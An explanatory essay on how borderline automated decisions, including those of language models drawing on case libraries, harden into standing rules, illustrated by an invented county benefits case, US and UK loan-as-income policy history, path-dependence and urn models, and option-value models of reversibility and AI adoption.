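# How an automated system's borderline decisions become permanent rules, and what it takes to reverse them

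## How one doubtful decision can become a standing rule

Governments, banks, insurers and online platforms use software to decide who gets a benefit or a refund and whose post comes down. The software applies written rules, but some cases, called *borderline cases*, are not settled by those rules. Competent people may disagree about them, or one system may give different answers when asked twice. Repeating a request is therefore a practical way to find such cases. *How Retrieved Past Cases Influence LLM Approval Decisions* (2026), an experiment on language models, started with 310 doubtful requests that a researcher wrote under policies such as Steam's refund terms and US tax-penalty relief. It kept the 65 that one model approved in one, two or three of four tries.

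An *automated ruling* is a decision on one case that software makes, or that a person makes and software then applies to other cases. It becomes a *precedent* when it makes a later, similar case more likely to get the same answer, whether or not anyone has to follow it. Lawyers often use the word more narrowly, for decisions that bind a court. The broader sense suits software better because an old case can affect a program's output even when nothing requires the program to follow it. *Alignment as Jurisprudence* (2026) describes training data as playing the same role in AI that precedent plays in law, and says that a precedent can affect later cases either as an example or as a rule.

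*Codification* means turning one or more rulings into a general rule in staff guidance, program code or a model's training data. A *dependent system* is any software, organisation or procedure that uses the ruling or rule as an input. *Reversal* means withdrawing the ruling or rule, stopping its use in dependent systems, and repairing the decisions already based on it.

Whether money borrowed from a relative counts as income is a borderline question that two countries have handled differently. In the United States, the Social Security Administration's *SI 00815.350 Proceeds of a Loan* (2003) does not count money from a genuine loan as income, because the borrower has to pay it back. In Britain, Roger Evans told Parliament on behalf of the social security department that loan money may count as income if it arrives regularly (Hansard, 1996). In *Morrell v. Secretary of State for Work and Pensions*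 (2003), the Court of Appeal held that rent money a mother had lent her daughter for much of four years was income, because the daughter had no certain and immediate duty to repay it. The judges left open whether a loan must recur to count as income, although the official whose decision they upheld had treated recurrence as a requirement.

### An invented case in six stages

In this invented example, a county benefits office uses a program to decide claims. The county's rules count "regular payments from other people" as income and do not mention loans. Ana, a claimant who has lost her job, borrows $200 a month from her brother and has promised to repay him once she works again.

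1. The ruling. The program counts the $200 as income and cuts Ana's benefit. If someone ran her file ten times, the program would count the money six times and ignore it four times. Nobody does, and the record holds one word, "income", so the doubt has already gone. Undoing the ruling is still cheap. An official changes one decision and pays one person the difference.

2. Reuse as an example. The office keeps a case library, a store of past cases and outcomes that the program searches when a new claim arrives. Ana's case comes up whenever a claimant mentions money from family, and over the next year the program treats forty more loans the same way. Those cases enter the library too. An official who looks there finds forty-one cases in agreement and may take them for forty-one separate judgements, when forty of them lean on Ana's. Her reasons for calling the money a loan do not fit into the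 library's short summaries. Deleting her case no longer undoes the ruling, because the other forty would go on steering new claims. Someone has to trace them, remove them and decide them afresh.

3. A line in staff guidance. A policy officer notices the pattern and adds a sentence to the manual: "Count regular money from relatives as income, including loans." The alternatives drop out here, for instance counting only loans that have no repayment plan. Guidance can preserve more than this. The Social Security Administration's *SI 01120.220 Cash Loans* (2024) sets five tests for an informal loan and works through examples on both sides of the line. If an adult child gives a parent $200 a month and does not require repayment, the money is not a loan. If a parent pays $300 a month in rent and does require repayment, it is a loan, even where the claimant hopes to repay out of the very benefit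 she is applying for. But the agency also tells staff not to re-examine a loan that someone has already found genuine, unless the claimant gave incorrect information. To undo its own line, the county has to rewrite the manual, tell every caseworker, and find the training slides and crib sheets that repeat it.

4. A coded rule. The county hires a supplier to build a faster program, and a programmer turns the manual's sentence into a condition: if the payer is a relative and the payment is monthly, add the amount to income. The new online form has boxes for who paid and how often. It has no box for whether the claimant must repay, so the office stops collecting the fact on which the question turned. Something like this has happened in practice. *When is automated decision making legitimate?*, a chapter of a textbook on fairness and machine learning, recounts how an assessor for a state care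 programme filled in a field about foot problems. The assessor entered none, because the person was an amputee. Reversal at this stage takes a new question on the form, a change to the supplier's contract, fresh testing, and letters to past claimants asking for information that the office never gathered.

5. Other programs that read the result. The housing office, the school-meals scheme and the debt-collection unit all import the county's "monthly income" figure. They get a number, with nothing to show that part of it is a loan. At a 2024 workshop that Albiston, Breaux and colleagues (2026), in *Report on the Designing Accountable Software Systems Workshop*, summarise, participants warned of "measurement creep", in which people put a measure to uses its designers never intended. The county now needs a list of everyone who reads the figure, and it may not have one. Each reader also has its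 own decisions to redo. One remedy, which *Law at the Speed of AI* (2026) proposes for contracts and similar instruments that govern AI agents, is to have them refer to a coded provision, so that a change in the law reaches all of them. That would make a bad rule easier to withdraw. It would also spread a bad rule just as fast, and decisions already made would stay as they were.

6. The departure of the people who knew. The policy officer retires and the supplier loses the contract. Their successors find a line in a manual, a condition in the code and years of consistent decisions, with no sign that anyone ever hesitated. Before the county can weigh a reversal, somebody has to discover that there was a choice. The British case is a useful contrast here. The Court of Appeal put its unanswered question into a published judgment, where a lawyer can still find it.

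A ruling may not go through all six stages. Ana might appeal in the first month, or the policy officer might ask a lawyer before writing the line. Because this case is invented, we cannot infer from it how often real rulings go through all six.

### Two routes into software

An official wrote the policy behind Ana's rule, and a programmer turned it into code. The county could instead have trained a machine-learning system to reproduce its past decisions. Albiston and colleagues call these routes "top down" and "bottom up", and the workshop's participants listed different failures for each. The top-down route can fail through coding errors, ambiguous terms and the loss of human discretion. A bottom-up system can repeat the bias in past decisions, and its data reduce many considerations to a few measurable ones. The list comes from discussion among 78 specialists, so it doesn't show how often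 these failures occur.

Borderline questions are hard to translate into code. Australian commentators cited in *Law at the Speed of AI* observe that only prescriptive rules are easy to code, and that a provision calling for judgement needs a human decision-maker. If the policy is vague and no such person is available, programmers may settle the question themselves, and so in effect take over the authority to define policy, according to *When is automated decision making legitimate?* Their decision does at least leave a line of code that an engineer can find and change.

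A learned policy usually has no such line. Ana's case and its forty successors would each have slightly changed the model's internal numbers, along with thousands of unrelated cases. To remove the ruling, the county would have to correct the old decisions in the training data, retrain the model and check that nothing else had changed. Some learned systems depend less directly on past rulings because their developers train them to predict an outcome, such as whether a borrower repays, rather than to imitate earlier deciders. A language model that reads both a manual and a case library can pick up the same ruling from both.

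Someone who thinks the software has the rule wrong has few ways to challenge it. The workshop's participants noted that no "code court" exists to judge whether a program implements a law correctly.

### Stopping a rule and repairing its effects

Repairing a rule's effects means going back to people it has already harmed, which is often slower and less complete than stopping the rule for future decisions. The American loan policy is a good example, though officials applied that rule and software only recorded the results.

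Supplemental Security Income is a US benefit for people with little money who are old, blind or disabled. The Social Security Administration's *SSR 92-8p* (1992) traces one of the program's policies to a 1978 ruling that described a loan as an advance of money. Under that description, food or shelter from a relative in the same household could not be a loan, so the agency counted it as income even if the claimant had to pay for it later. Such rulings do not have the force of law, but everyone in the agency must follow them as precedents. A federal appeals court rejected the distinction between cash and food in 1986. In 1988 the agency accepted that decision in the three states the court covers but kept its old policy elsewhere. A second appeals court agreed with the first in 1991.

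On December 16, 1991, the agency ended the old policy with a five-page teletype to its offices, and the new policy took effect the next day. The Social Security Administration's *HA 01540.032 LaBelle, et al. v. Sullivan* (1993) reproduces the teletype. Staff were to disregard a particular paragraph of the manual, ask new applicants whether they had to pay the householder back, and enter zero in an existing income field with the label "a loan". The revised manual pages followed in July 1992 and the formal national ruling in September.

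How far back the agency would correct its decisions depended on where people lived. The teletype let staff reopen decisions up to one year old. In Louisiana, Mississippi and Texas, claimants could ask the agency to apply the new policy to decisions as far back as November 1986. A court settlement for Alabama, Florida and Georgia went back to January 1990. In Missouri the cut-off was July 1990. The agency began writing to possible victims there only on March 30, 1994, more than two years after it had dropped the rule, according to the Social Security Administration's *I-5-4-47. Medellin v. Shalala* (1995), and gave them 60 days to answer. A Missouri judge had wanted to include people whose claims had lapsed since November 1986, because the first court defeat should have put the agency on notice. The agency appealed and won, so those people got nothing from the case.

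Some of these limits are deliberate. Section 27 of Britain's *Social Security Act 1998* restricts what other claimants can recover after one claimant's appeal shows that a decision was wrong in law. They generally benefit only from the date of the appeal ruling. A government can defend such a limit as protection for its budget and for settled decisions, but people who did not know they had something to appeal miss out on payments for the earlier period.

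### Why organisations want rulings to last

There are good reasons for a decision to persist. If the county's program counted Ana's loan but ignored her neighbour's identical one, the difference would be hard to justify. *When is automated decision making legitimate?* gives two objections to such inconsistency: it treats similar people differently without a reason, and it prevents people from foreseeing decisions and planning their lives around them. Settled rulings also save work. When the Social Security Administration tells staff not to reopen the question of whether a loan was genuine, they don't have to collect statements from the borrower and lender a second time.

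Applying a decision consistently does not give it a reason it lacked at the start. The same chapter gives the example of a coach who always picks a track team by the colour of the runners' shoes. Ana's ruling is more defensible, because a sensible official could have decided either way, and on such questions having a settled answer may matter more than having the better one. But the county can no longer tell whether its rule is a settled answer to a hard question or the result of an old accident.

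### What each kind of evidence can answer

Whether real systems behave like the invented county is a factual matter, and no single method settles it.

- Formal models can show under what conditions an early ruling persists, and when it is worth paying to keep a decision reversible. Their results hold only as far as their assumptions do.
- Controlled experiments can test whether a language model decides differently after it sees earlier decisions, or after its own outputs come back to it as examples.
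- Records of deployed systems, among them an image bank that led to the removal of a cartoon and a benefits system in Colorado, can establish that a mistake spread in practice. They are poor guides to how often this happens.
- Histories of reversal can show how long it took to stop a rule, what the repair cost and whom it missed.
- Audits and surveys can estimate how commonly organisations lose the staff, suppliers and documents that would explain a rule.
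- Legal texts establish what an organisation must record, explain or correct, but not whether it does so.
- Studies of expiry dates and scheduled review can test whether a deadline makes anyone reconsider a rule, or only renew it.

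## Models of why early rulings persist

Economists call a process *path dependent* when early events, even chance ones, shape the later outcome because each step makes the same step more likely or cheaper next time. They developed the idea largely to explain why one technology can drive out another that is just as good. It fits the invented county benefits office because the ruling on Ana's loan could almost as easily have gone the other way, yet it governed claims years later.

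*On Competing Technologies and Historical Small Events* (Arthur, 1983) models a contest between two new technologies, A and B, to replace an obsolete one. Half the buyers prefer A and half prefer B. Each buys once, when the old machine wears out, and picks whichever technology has the higher payoff at that moment. An observer knows everything about the buyers except the order in which they arrive. The result depends on how a technology's payoff changes as more people adopt it.

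- Constant returns. If popularity makes no difference, all buyers follow their own preference. A's lead over B wanders like a gambler's winnings, but it shrinks as a proportion of total sales, and the market approaches an even split.
- Diminishing returns. Hydroelectric power gets dearer as the good dam sites run out. When popularity lowers the payoff in this way, buyers switch to whichever technology has fallen far enough behind, and the market again approaches an even split.
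- Increasing returns. If popularity raises the payoff, buyers switch to whichever technology is far enough ahead. Suppose that the buyers who prefer B value it ten points above A, and that each sale adds one point to a technology's payoff. Once A leads by eleven sales, they choose A too. Everyone then buys A, and its lead can only widen.

With increasing returns, chance will eventually carry one technology past such a threshold, but nobody can predict which one. The winner may be the worse of the two in the long run, and a small subsidy to the loser no longer changes anyone's choice. Arthur (1989), in *Competing Technologies, Increasing Returns, and Lock-In by Historical Events*, adds that lock-in can get worse when buyers form rational expectations about what later buyers will choose.

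Both technologies can survive, however, if the gains from popularity level off, for instance because engineers have little left to learn. Two kinds of cotton-spinning machine shared the market into the 1920s because they suited different grades of cotton. Arthur also assumes that nobody owns the technologies, so no firm can profit by sponsoring the better one through its early years.

### From markets to public offices and courts

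Pierson (2000) extended the argument to government in *Increasing Returns, Path Dependence, and the Study of Politics*. He took four sources of increasing returns from Arthur's later work, and the county has an example of each.

- Set-up costs. The county has paid a supplier to code its rule and would have to pay again to change it.
- Learning effects. Caseworkers have had practice with the rule and apply it quickly.
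- Coordination effects. An option gains value when others use it too. *Path Dependence*, an article on the economic history site EH.net, gives the example of railways, which gain more from a track gauge when more of the connecting lines use it. The housing office's software likewise expects the county's income figure in its present form.
- Adaptive expectations. People back the option they expect to prevail. Advisers who are sure the county will count a loan stop telling clients to argue the point.

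These effects vary in strength. The first and third would be weak if the county could change its rule in a settings menu and no other office used the figure.

Pierson thinks path dependence is at least as common in politics as in markets, and often harder to undo. A claimant cannot take her claim to a rival benefits office the way an employee with a bad boss can look for another job. Officials can use their authority to change the rules in their own favour. Political results are hard to measure and to trace to a cause, so people often keep mistaken beliefs, accepting information that confirms them and filtering out the rest. Politicians also focus on the short term, and most political institutions make it easier to keep a policy than to change it.

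Two economists, Liebowitz and Margolis, doubt that path dependence does much harm. In Pierson's account, they count a bad outcome as inefficient only if someone could have done better with the information available at the time. They argue that markets make such outcomes rare, because an investor who spots the better option can profit from backing it. Pierson replies that nobody can patent a better public institution or raise venture capital for one. His reply works well for a benefits office but is weaker for an insurer or an online platform, which may lose customers who notice a bad rule.

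Much of the evidence consists of things that have lasted, and increasing returns are only one possible reason they did. Pierson cites the political scientist Theda Skocpol's count of large American voluntary associations. Of 40 founded before 1900, ten still enrolled more than 1% of the population a century or more later. Self-reinforcement would produce that pattern, but so would steady demand for what the groups offered.

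*An Essay on The Existence and Causes of Path Dependence* (Page, 2005) shows that increasing returns are neither necessary nor sufficient for path dependence. A constraint can also cause it by ruling out the alternatives. The county's online form is such a constraint because it has no box for a duty to repay. A caseworker who wants to treat loans differently cannot do so, even if following the majority brings no advantage.

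Courts are an especially clear example because they follow precedent deliberately. Hathaway, in *Path Dependence in the Law* (2001), identifies three ways history shapes judge-made law. Through increasing returns, each decision makes a similar next decision more likely. The law also evolves in bursts between long stable periods, and existing doctrine limits what each burst can produce. Finally, several decision-makers consider competing alternatives in sequence, so the order in which questions reach them can affect the answer. Hathaway concludes that courts should consider loosening their commitment to precedent where they expect path dependence to be especially harmful. Bell, in *Path Dependence and Legal Development* (2013), links the scope for change to how "embedded" a rule is, meaning how many other parts of the law depend on it. The county's equivalent is the number of systems that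 use its income figure.

### An urn as a case library

Pierson and Page both illustrate the theory with a Polya urn. The urn starts with one red ball and one black ball. Someone draws a ball at random, puts it back with another of the same colour, and repeats.

A case library can work in the same way. It starts with one approval and one denial. For each new borderline case, the office copies the decision from a stored case drawn at random, then stores the new case too.

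Suppose the first new ruling is an approval. The library now holds two approvals and one denial, so approvals make up 2/3 of it. The next case has a 2/3 chance of being an approval, which would raise the share to 3/4, and a 1/3 chance of being a denial, which would lower it to 1/2. The expected share is therefore

2/3 × 3/4 + 1/3 × 1/2 = 2/3.

The same holds at every later step. If the library has A approvals among n rulings, the expected number of approvals after one more case is A + A/n. Dividing by n + 1 gives A/n, the same share as before. The expected share of approvals therefore stays at 2/3 however large the library grows. If the first ruling had been a denial, the expected share would have stayed at 1/3, so one ruling that could have gone either way changes the expected long-run share by 1/3.

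That is an average over many hypothetical libraries. Any one library can settle at almost any share of approvals. After a first approval, approvals have a three in four chance of ending up in the majority.

Later rulings have much less influence. One more denial would evenly split a library of two approvals and one denial. With 80 approvals and 20 denials, later rulings would have to include 60 more denials than approvals. An official could add 60 denials by hand, provided no new approvals arrived in the meantime. Without intervention, the library will almost never reach an even split. In about nineteen runs out of twenty, its long-run approval share stays within eight percentage points of 80%.

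### When someone decides a share of cases afresh

Few offices copy every decision. Suppose that someone decides a share s of the borderline cases on their merits, ignoring the library, and that the program copies the rest. Let m be the approval rate that fresh decisions would produce, and x the approval share in a library of n rulings. The chance that the next ruling is an approval is

s × m + (1 − s) × x, which equals x − s(x − m).

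Each new ruling has a weight of 1/(n + 1) in the enlarged library, so on average it multiplies the gap between x and m by 1 − s/(n + 1). Over successive rulings, these factors multiply together. For large n, each factor is close to e^(−s/n), and the sum of 1/n over a long run of cases is close to the logarithm of the ratio of the library's final size to its initial size. The expected gap therefore shrinks roughly as n^(−s).

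| Share decided afresh (s) | Gap left after the library grows a hundredfold | Growth needed to halve the gap |
|---|---|---|
| 5% | 79% | about 1,000,000 times |
| 10% | 63% | about 1,000 times |
| 20% | 40% | 32 times |
| 50% | 10% | 4 times |

The library in the earlier example starts with 80 approvals and 20 denials. Suppose fresh decisions would approve half of all borderline cases. When the library reaches 10,000 rulings, its expected approval share is about 74% if someone decides 5% of cases afresh, and 53% if someone decides half of them that way.

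Page points out that history can affect every outcome along the way without affecting where a process ends up. In the plain urn it affects both. With any fresh decisions at all, the library eventually approaches the merits-based rate, whatever the first ruling was, but this is little help to a claimant if the library has to grow a millionfold to close half the gap.

Fresh decisions also narrow the gap more when they come early. If someone decides half the new cases afresh, a library of 10 rulings needs 30 new cases to halve its gap, about 15 of them decided afresh. A library of 10,000 rulings needs 30,000 new cases, about 15,000 of them decided afresh.

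Early rulings persist mostly because the office stores copied decisions along with fresh ones. If the office with 100 rulings added only fresh decisions to its library, 100 of them would halve the gap, which would take about 2,000 cases at a 5% rate of fresh decisions. If it stores everything, its library has to reach roughly 105 million rulings to halve the gap. An office could avoid this by labelling each stored ruling as copied or fresh and letting the program search only the fresh ones.

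### What the urn leaves out

A real program looks for similar cases rather than drawing them at random, so an early ruling may dominate one kind of claim and have no effect on others. The program may also read several cases and follow the majority, which strengthens lock-in. If a program draws three cases at random from a large library with 80% approvals and follows the majority, it approves about 90% of the time. The library then drifts towards unanimity instead of staying at 80%.

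Page points out that the order of events makes no difference in a Polya urn. Three approvals followed by a denial leave the same urn as a denial followed by three approvals. Order would matter in a program that favoured recent cases. Old rulings would drop out of its searches, but their copies would remain. If the program always copied one of the latest 100 rulings, chance would eventually make all its rulings the same.

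The urn model also leaves out manuals, coded rules and dependent systems. It measures the difficulty of reversal only by the number of contrary rulings needed, so it omits most of the obstacles to reversal that Pierson and Bell describe. It assumes that the merits-based rate never changes and that people keep applying however often the office turns down cases like theirs. A realistic value for s has to come from experiments that measure how far language models copy the decisions they are shown.

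### Settling a word too early

A program can also fix a word's meaning without a case library. Gur-Arieh, Wang and Fazelpour (2026) argue in *Ambiguity Collapse by LLMs* that language models often do this too soon. They call it *ambiguity collapse* when a word has several legitimate readings and a model picks one, bypassing the arguments through which people usually settle such questions. This can happen with words that have several distinct meanings, such as "harmful", and with words that have one meaning but unclear boundaries, such as "tall". In 2023 an Iowa school district used ChatGPT to check its library catalogue for books that a state law prohibited because they depicted "sex acts". A yes or no answer hides the fact that a book like the Bible is a borderline case.

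The collapse turns into *interpretive lock-in* when people reuse the answer until it becomes the default meaning. For example, some social scientists use language models to label posts as "toxic" or "pro-democratic". Other researchers then treat the labels as ground truth, so the model's standard for toxicity affects their results even though no one has argued for it.

Courts run the same risk, because a precedent limits later courts. Gur-Arieh and colleagues describe two habits judges have developed to contain that risk. Some judges settle only the dispute before them and avoid pronouncing on theory, as the Court of Appeal did in the case of a mother's loans to her daughter. Courts can also decline to decide a case because the person suing lacks a sufficient stake in it, the dispute hasn't developed far enough, or a decision would no longer make a difference.

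A program that must answer "approve" or "deny" cannot rule narrowly or decline to decide unless its designers provide for it. Both practices have equivalents in the urn model. An office rules narrowly when it decides a case but keeps the result out of the library. A program declines to decide when it passes a case to a person, which increases the share of cases decided afresh.

Gur-Arieh and colleagues offer a conceptual argument with examples and do not estimate how often lock-in happens. They accept that a model often has to choose one reading to be useful, and that people and institutions settle ambiguous words all the time. They argue that language models differ because they are cheap enough to run that they can apply one reading on a huge scale, users tend to treat the output as final, and there is usually no identifiable author or procedure through which to contest it. The last point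 seems the strongest, because an agency can also apply a bad reading to millions of people, but it normally has to publish that reading somewhere.

One of their more speculative suggestions could backfire. They imagine a model that compares each new post with a curated set of allowed and prohibited examples, much as a common-law judge compares a case with precedents. If people choose the examples and revisit them, this might keep a contested term open to argument. If the platform adds the model's own answers to the set, each ruling makes similar rulings more likely, as in the urn model.

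### Many offices, one model

So far, each office has had its own library and its own first ruling, good or bad by chance. If ten offices independently decide an evenly balanced case, they have a 1 in 512 chance of all reaching the same answer, so an auditor who found them unanimous could reasonably infer that the case was clear. But if all ten ask the same model and get the same answer, their unanimity is no evidence that the answer is right.

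*LLMs in Interpreting Legal Documents* (Corbo, 2026) applies to law the concern about "algorithmic monoculture" that Kleinberg and Raghavan raised in 2021. Even if a model is more accurate than any alternative, the overall quality of decisions may fall once every legal body uses it, because they all make the same errors. Unusual readings also disappear. When an American judge asked ChatGPT for the ordinary meaning of "toboggan", it described a sled and left out the regional meaning, a stocking cap. A judge who grew up with the other meaning might catch the omission, but fewer people would be in a position to notice it if every court relied on the same answer.

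It is less clear how uniform the models are. Gur-Arieh and colleagues cite an experiment in which He and colleagues had independently trained models apply the written principles that Anthropic, an AI company, uses in training. In 85% of scenarios, the models disagreed about what benefits humanity. An organisation can use such disagreement to find its borderline cases, but only if it runs several models.

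### Correction through repeated challenge

*The Path Dependence of the Law*, a study of the American judge Oliver Wendell Holmes's essay *The Path of the Law*, sets out the arguments for and against precedent. Precedent makes decisions predictable and restrains decision-makers with unusual preferences. But it also makes the law slower to adjust, and it may stop judges from noticing that conditions have changed, because a judge who sees nothing new in a case has little need to justify the decision.

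Sourgens (2016), in *The Virtue of Path Dependence in the Law*, makes the more ambitious claim that path dependence lets the law slowly make lasting improvements and include people it once excluded. The argument relies on courts staying open to new facts, weighing the interests of those affected, and examining their own precedents critically. A program that matches short case summaries does none of these things by default.

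Other theorists argue that litigants help remove bad rules. A bad rule harms people more than a good one, so they have more reason to challenge it in court. Courts therefore hear more challenges to bad rules, and even judges who decided at random would overturn more bad rules than good ones. In the urn model, this means that the share of cases decided afresh is highest where the stored rulings are worst, which is much better than deciding a flat 5% of cases afresh.

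Some legal scholars criticize the theory. *Precedential Cascades* reports the objection that judges, often by design, don't bear the costs of an inefficient rule as a business would, so they can pursue other ends. Zywicki, in *The Rise and Fall of Efficiency in the Common Law*, links the efficiency of the older common law to weak precedent and competition among courts, and argues that this efficiency declined as those institutions changed. If that is right, correction works best where decision-makers are fairly free to depart from earlier rulings and people can take their disputes elsewhere. Neither condition holds in a county with one program and one case library.

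Schauer (2006), in *Do Cases Make Bad Law?*, questions whether individual cases are a good source of rules. Holmes thought that only great or hard cases distort the law. Schauer answers that the facts of ordinary cases also sway the judges who decide them, so a rule may suit the case that produced it and fit others badly. The county has nearly the reverse problem, because its library keeps so few of Ana's facts that a later claimant could not show how her case differs from Ana's.

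A challenge can correct an automated ruling only if the person who lost learns of the decision and its basis, and has enough at stake to contest it. Someone must then decide the case without consulting the same program or library. Finally, the office must put the result back into the library, the manual and the code, or the program will repeat the old answer to the next claimant. Courts routinely provide most of this through published reasons and appeals to a higher court. An automated system provides it only if somebody builds it in, and many of its decisions, such as cutting a monthly benefit by $200, are too small to be worth a lawyer's time.

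Appeals can also correct decisions in only one direction, because nobody appeals against a mistaken approval. Suppose the county decides cases afresh only on appeal, one in ten denied claimants appeals, and half of those win. Then 5% of denials become approvals before they enter the library. By the same arithmetic as before, a library with 80% denials would still have about 64% after growing a hundredfold. Given enough time, the share of denials would fall past the merits-based rate and toward zero.

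A system could look for doubtful cases instead of waiting for complaints. Gur-Arieh and colleagues describe a content-moderation process, which they credit to Dave Wilner, in which a model judges each case against several paraphrases of the same policy. If the verdicts differ, the system flags the case as borderline and sends it to the people who write the policy. This catches mistaken approvals as well as mistaken denials, and it doesn't require anyone to pay for an appeal. But it works only while the model's verdicts still vary, as the county program's did at first on Ana's loan. With forty-one matching cases in its library, the program might count such a loan every time, and the check would flag nothing.

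## Models of what reversibility is worth

The urn model can show how long an early ruling is likely to last, but not how much the ability to undo it is worth to an office. Arrow and Fisher (1974), in *Environmental Preservation, Uncertainty, and Irreversibility*, and Claude Henry, in a separate paper the same year, studied the value of reversibility in choices such as whether to build on wilderness. Building is permanent, while preserving the land leaves both possibilities open. Better information about which is more valuable will come later. Comparing only today's average forecasts undervalues preservation because it ignores the chance to choose again with that information. Economists call the amount by which preservation is undervalued *option value*.

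Fisher (1997), in *Investment Under Uncertainty and Option Value in Environmental Economics*, writes it out for two periods. Let P be the later benefit of preserving the land and D the later benefit of building on it, both uncertain today. Option value is

E[max(P, D)] − max(E[P], E[D]),

where E means the average over everything that might happen. The first term is the average result for someone who learns the truth and then picks the better course. The second is the result for someone who has to pick on averages. The first can never be smaller, even for a decision-maker who doesn't mind risk. But there has to be something to learn, as the OECD points out in its account of cost-benefit analysis. If no better information will ever arrive, keeping a choice open gains nothing.

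### A coded rule over ten years

Suppose the county codes a rule that will run for ten years. With probability 0.6 the rule is right and gains 10 a year compared with deciding cases by hand. With probability 0.4 it is wrong and loses 12 a year. These figures include what claimants gain and lose, since an office that counted only its own budget might profit from a wrong rule. The county learns whether the rule is right after one year, and gains and losses count equally in every year.

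If the county can never withdraw the rule, its expected value is

0.6 × 100 − 0.4 × 120 = 12.

If the county can reverse the rule for 20, a wrong rule costs 12 in the first year plus 20 for the reversal, and nothing after that. The expected value is

0.6 × 100 − 0.4 × 32 = 47.2.

Being able to reverse is therefore worth 35.2, and the county should pay up to that much in advance for it.

After year one, a wrong rule has nine more years of losses ahead, totaling 108. If reversal costs less than that, each extra unit of cost takes 0.4 off the rule's value today, because there is a 0.4 chance of having to pay it. If reversal costs more than 108, nobody reverses the rule and its value falls back to 12, even though the county may still have full legal power to change it.

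Now suppose each dependent system adds 8 to the cost of reversal, for tracing the figure, changing the software and redoing decisions.

| Dependent systems | Reversal cost | Expected value of the rule |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 20 | 47.2 |
| 3 | 44 | 37.6 |
| 6 | 68 | 28.0 |
| 9 | 92 | 18.4 |
| 11 | 108 | 12.0 |
| 12 | 116 | 12.0 |

Each of the first eleven systems to connect reduces the value of the rule by 3.2. The twelfth doesn't reduce it further, because by then the option to reverse the rule is already gone. The housing office doesn't consider this loss when it decides to import the county's income figure, so it would connect even if the convenience were worth only 1 to it. A county that wanted to keep its rule reversible could charge for each connection or require every importing office to be able to recalculate its own decisions.

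The flat cost of 8 per office is invented, and real costs vary more. Correcting two offices that share a data feed may cost little more than correcting one, while correcting an office that passes the figure on to others may cost far more.

### Collingridge's dilemma

In *The Social Control of Technology* (1980), David Collingridge described what is now called the Collingridge dilemma. While a technology is new, people can change it easily but can't foresee its harmful effects. By the time those effects are clear, so much depends on the technology that changing it is slow and expensive.

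The county can face the same problem if it takes longer than a year to learn the truth. Suppose one new dependent system connects each year. After t years, reversal costs 20 + 8t and prevents losses of 12 × (10 − t). Both equal 60 after five years. If the county discovers its mistake after six years, it would have to spend 68 to prevent losses of 48, so it keeps a rule it knows to be wrong. A rule with no end date would stay worth reversing for longer, because its future losses would not shrink each year.

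In *How Learning About Harms Impacts the Optimal Rate of Artificial Intelligence Adoption*, Gans (2024) describes a version of the dilemma in AI research. Market pressure and the race to beat benchmarks concentrate work on a few designs. When a harm surfaces, the leading design may be so far ahead that regulators have no safer alternative to steer people towards. Gans cites research on nuclear power, where early choices made for military reasons shaped later reactors at the expense of safety and efficiency. He proposes funding work on rival designs before anyone knows they will be needed. In the newspaper article *The Right Way to Regulate AI* (2024), he also recommends small experiments while people can still limit the damage.

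Neither remedy requires predicting the harm. The county could likewise keep deciding some cases by hand, and keep a box on its form for the duty to repay, without knowing whether the rule will turn out badly.

### Waiting and trying

The county could also wait a year before coding anything. If it learns during that year whether the rule is right, it adopts the rule only if it is, and the expected value is 0.6 × 90 = 54. That is much higher than the value of an irreversible launch, and higher even than the value of a launch that the county can reverse for 20.

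In Fisher's formula, the later benefit of having no rule is 0, and the later benefit of having one is either 90 or −108, which averages 10.8. If the county waits and adopts the rule only if the benefit turns out to be 90, the average rises to 54. The option value is therefore 54 − 10.8 = 43.2, while waiting gives up only the first year's expected gain of 1.2. *Irreversibility, Uncertainty, and Cyclical Investment* (Bernanke 1980) derives the general test that a firm should make an irreversible investment only when the cost of deferring it exceeds the expected value of the information that waiting would bring. Adopting the rule now fails that test, so the county should wait.

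Avinash Dixit and Robert Pindyck gave the general treatment in their 1994 book *Investment under Uncertainty*. They compare an opportunity to invest with a financial option, which gives its holder the right to buy a share later at a set price. Fisher argues that their option value and the environmental one are formally the same. Traeger (2014), in *On option values in environmental and resource economics*, finds them related but distinct, and the county's figures support this. The environmental measure, the value of learning if the county waits, is 43.2. The Dixit–Pindyck measure, the net advantage of waiting over launching at once, is 42. The difference of 1.2 is what the county gives up in the first year.

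All of this assumes that the county can learn about the rule without using it. A lawyer's opinion or a check of old files might settle whether loans should count as income. Neither would show whether claimants respond to the rule by no longer borrowing from relatives and falling behind on rent instead. If the county can learn this only by using the rule, waiting a year before an irreversible launch just shortens the time the rule is in use and lowers its value from 12 to 10.8.

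### Models of AI adoption

Recent economic models of AI reach different conclusions about how cautious to be, largely because their assumptions on this point differ. *Regulating Transformative Technologies* (Acemoglu and Lensman, 2024) assumes that evidence about whether a new technology is harmful comes from the passage of time alone. Each sector can switch to the new technology, which improves faster than the old one but may turn out to be harmful. If it does, some sectors that adopted it cannot switch back. The longer nothing goes wrong, the safer the technology looks, so the best policy is to adopt it gradually, starting where the potential damage is smallest.

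Acemoglu and Lensman's numerical illustration assumes a 20% chance of a disaster, which would take 20 years on average to appear. Half the adopting sectors would then be unable to stop using the technology, and would suffer damages of one to five times their output. Under these assumptions, adoption should take about 40 years to complete if the new technology grows by 2.6% a year, and almost 60 years if it grows by 3.8%. Faster growth calls for more delay because the damage grows with the technology's capabilities. This result holds only when the damage outweighs the benefits, and Acemoglu and Lensman urge caution in interpreting their conclusions.

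In this model, private firms adopt too fast because they bear only part of the harm. The tax that corrects this is proportional to the probability that a sector will be unable to switch back. The county's charge for each new connection would follow the same logic.

Gans assumes instead that harm shows up only through use. In this two-period model, the chance of detecting a real harm in the first period equals the share of possible uses that have adopted the technology. The table gives Gans's results relative to a planner who cannot learn. Here, an optimist would adopt the technology given today's odds, and a pessimist would not.

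| How people learn | Adoption can be undone | Adoption is permanent |
|---|---|---|
| Through use | Adopt faster | Optimists slow down; pessimists may try a little |
| Through time or laboratory tests | No change | Optimists slow down; pessimists do not change |

The county's figures show how strong the first result is. If the county can never withdraw its rule, launching is worthwhile only if the chance that the rule is wrong is below 45%. If it can withdraw the rule at no cost after a year's use, that threshold rises to 89%. Easy reversal justifies trying rules that are probably wrong, provided that the trial reveals whether they are and that the people affected can tolerate one bad year. The model adds up gains and losses but does not account for how they are distributed.

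When adoption is permanent, a partial launch can be the best option. Suppose the county applies its rule to half of all cases and can never release those cases from it. Gans assumes the county has an even chance of detecting a wrong rule in the first year. If it detects no problem, it extends the rule to the remaining cases. The expected value is 22.2, compared with 12 for launching everywhere at once.

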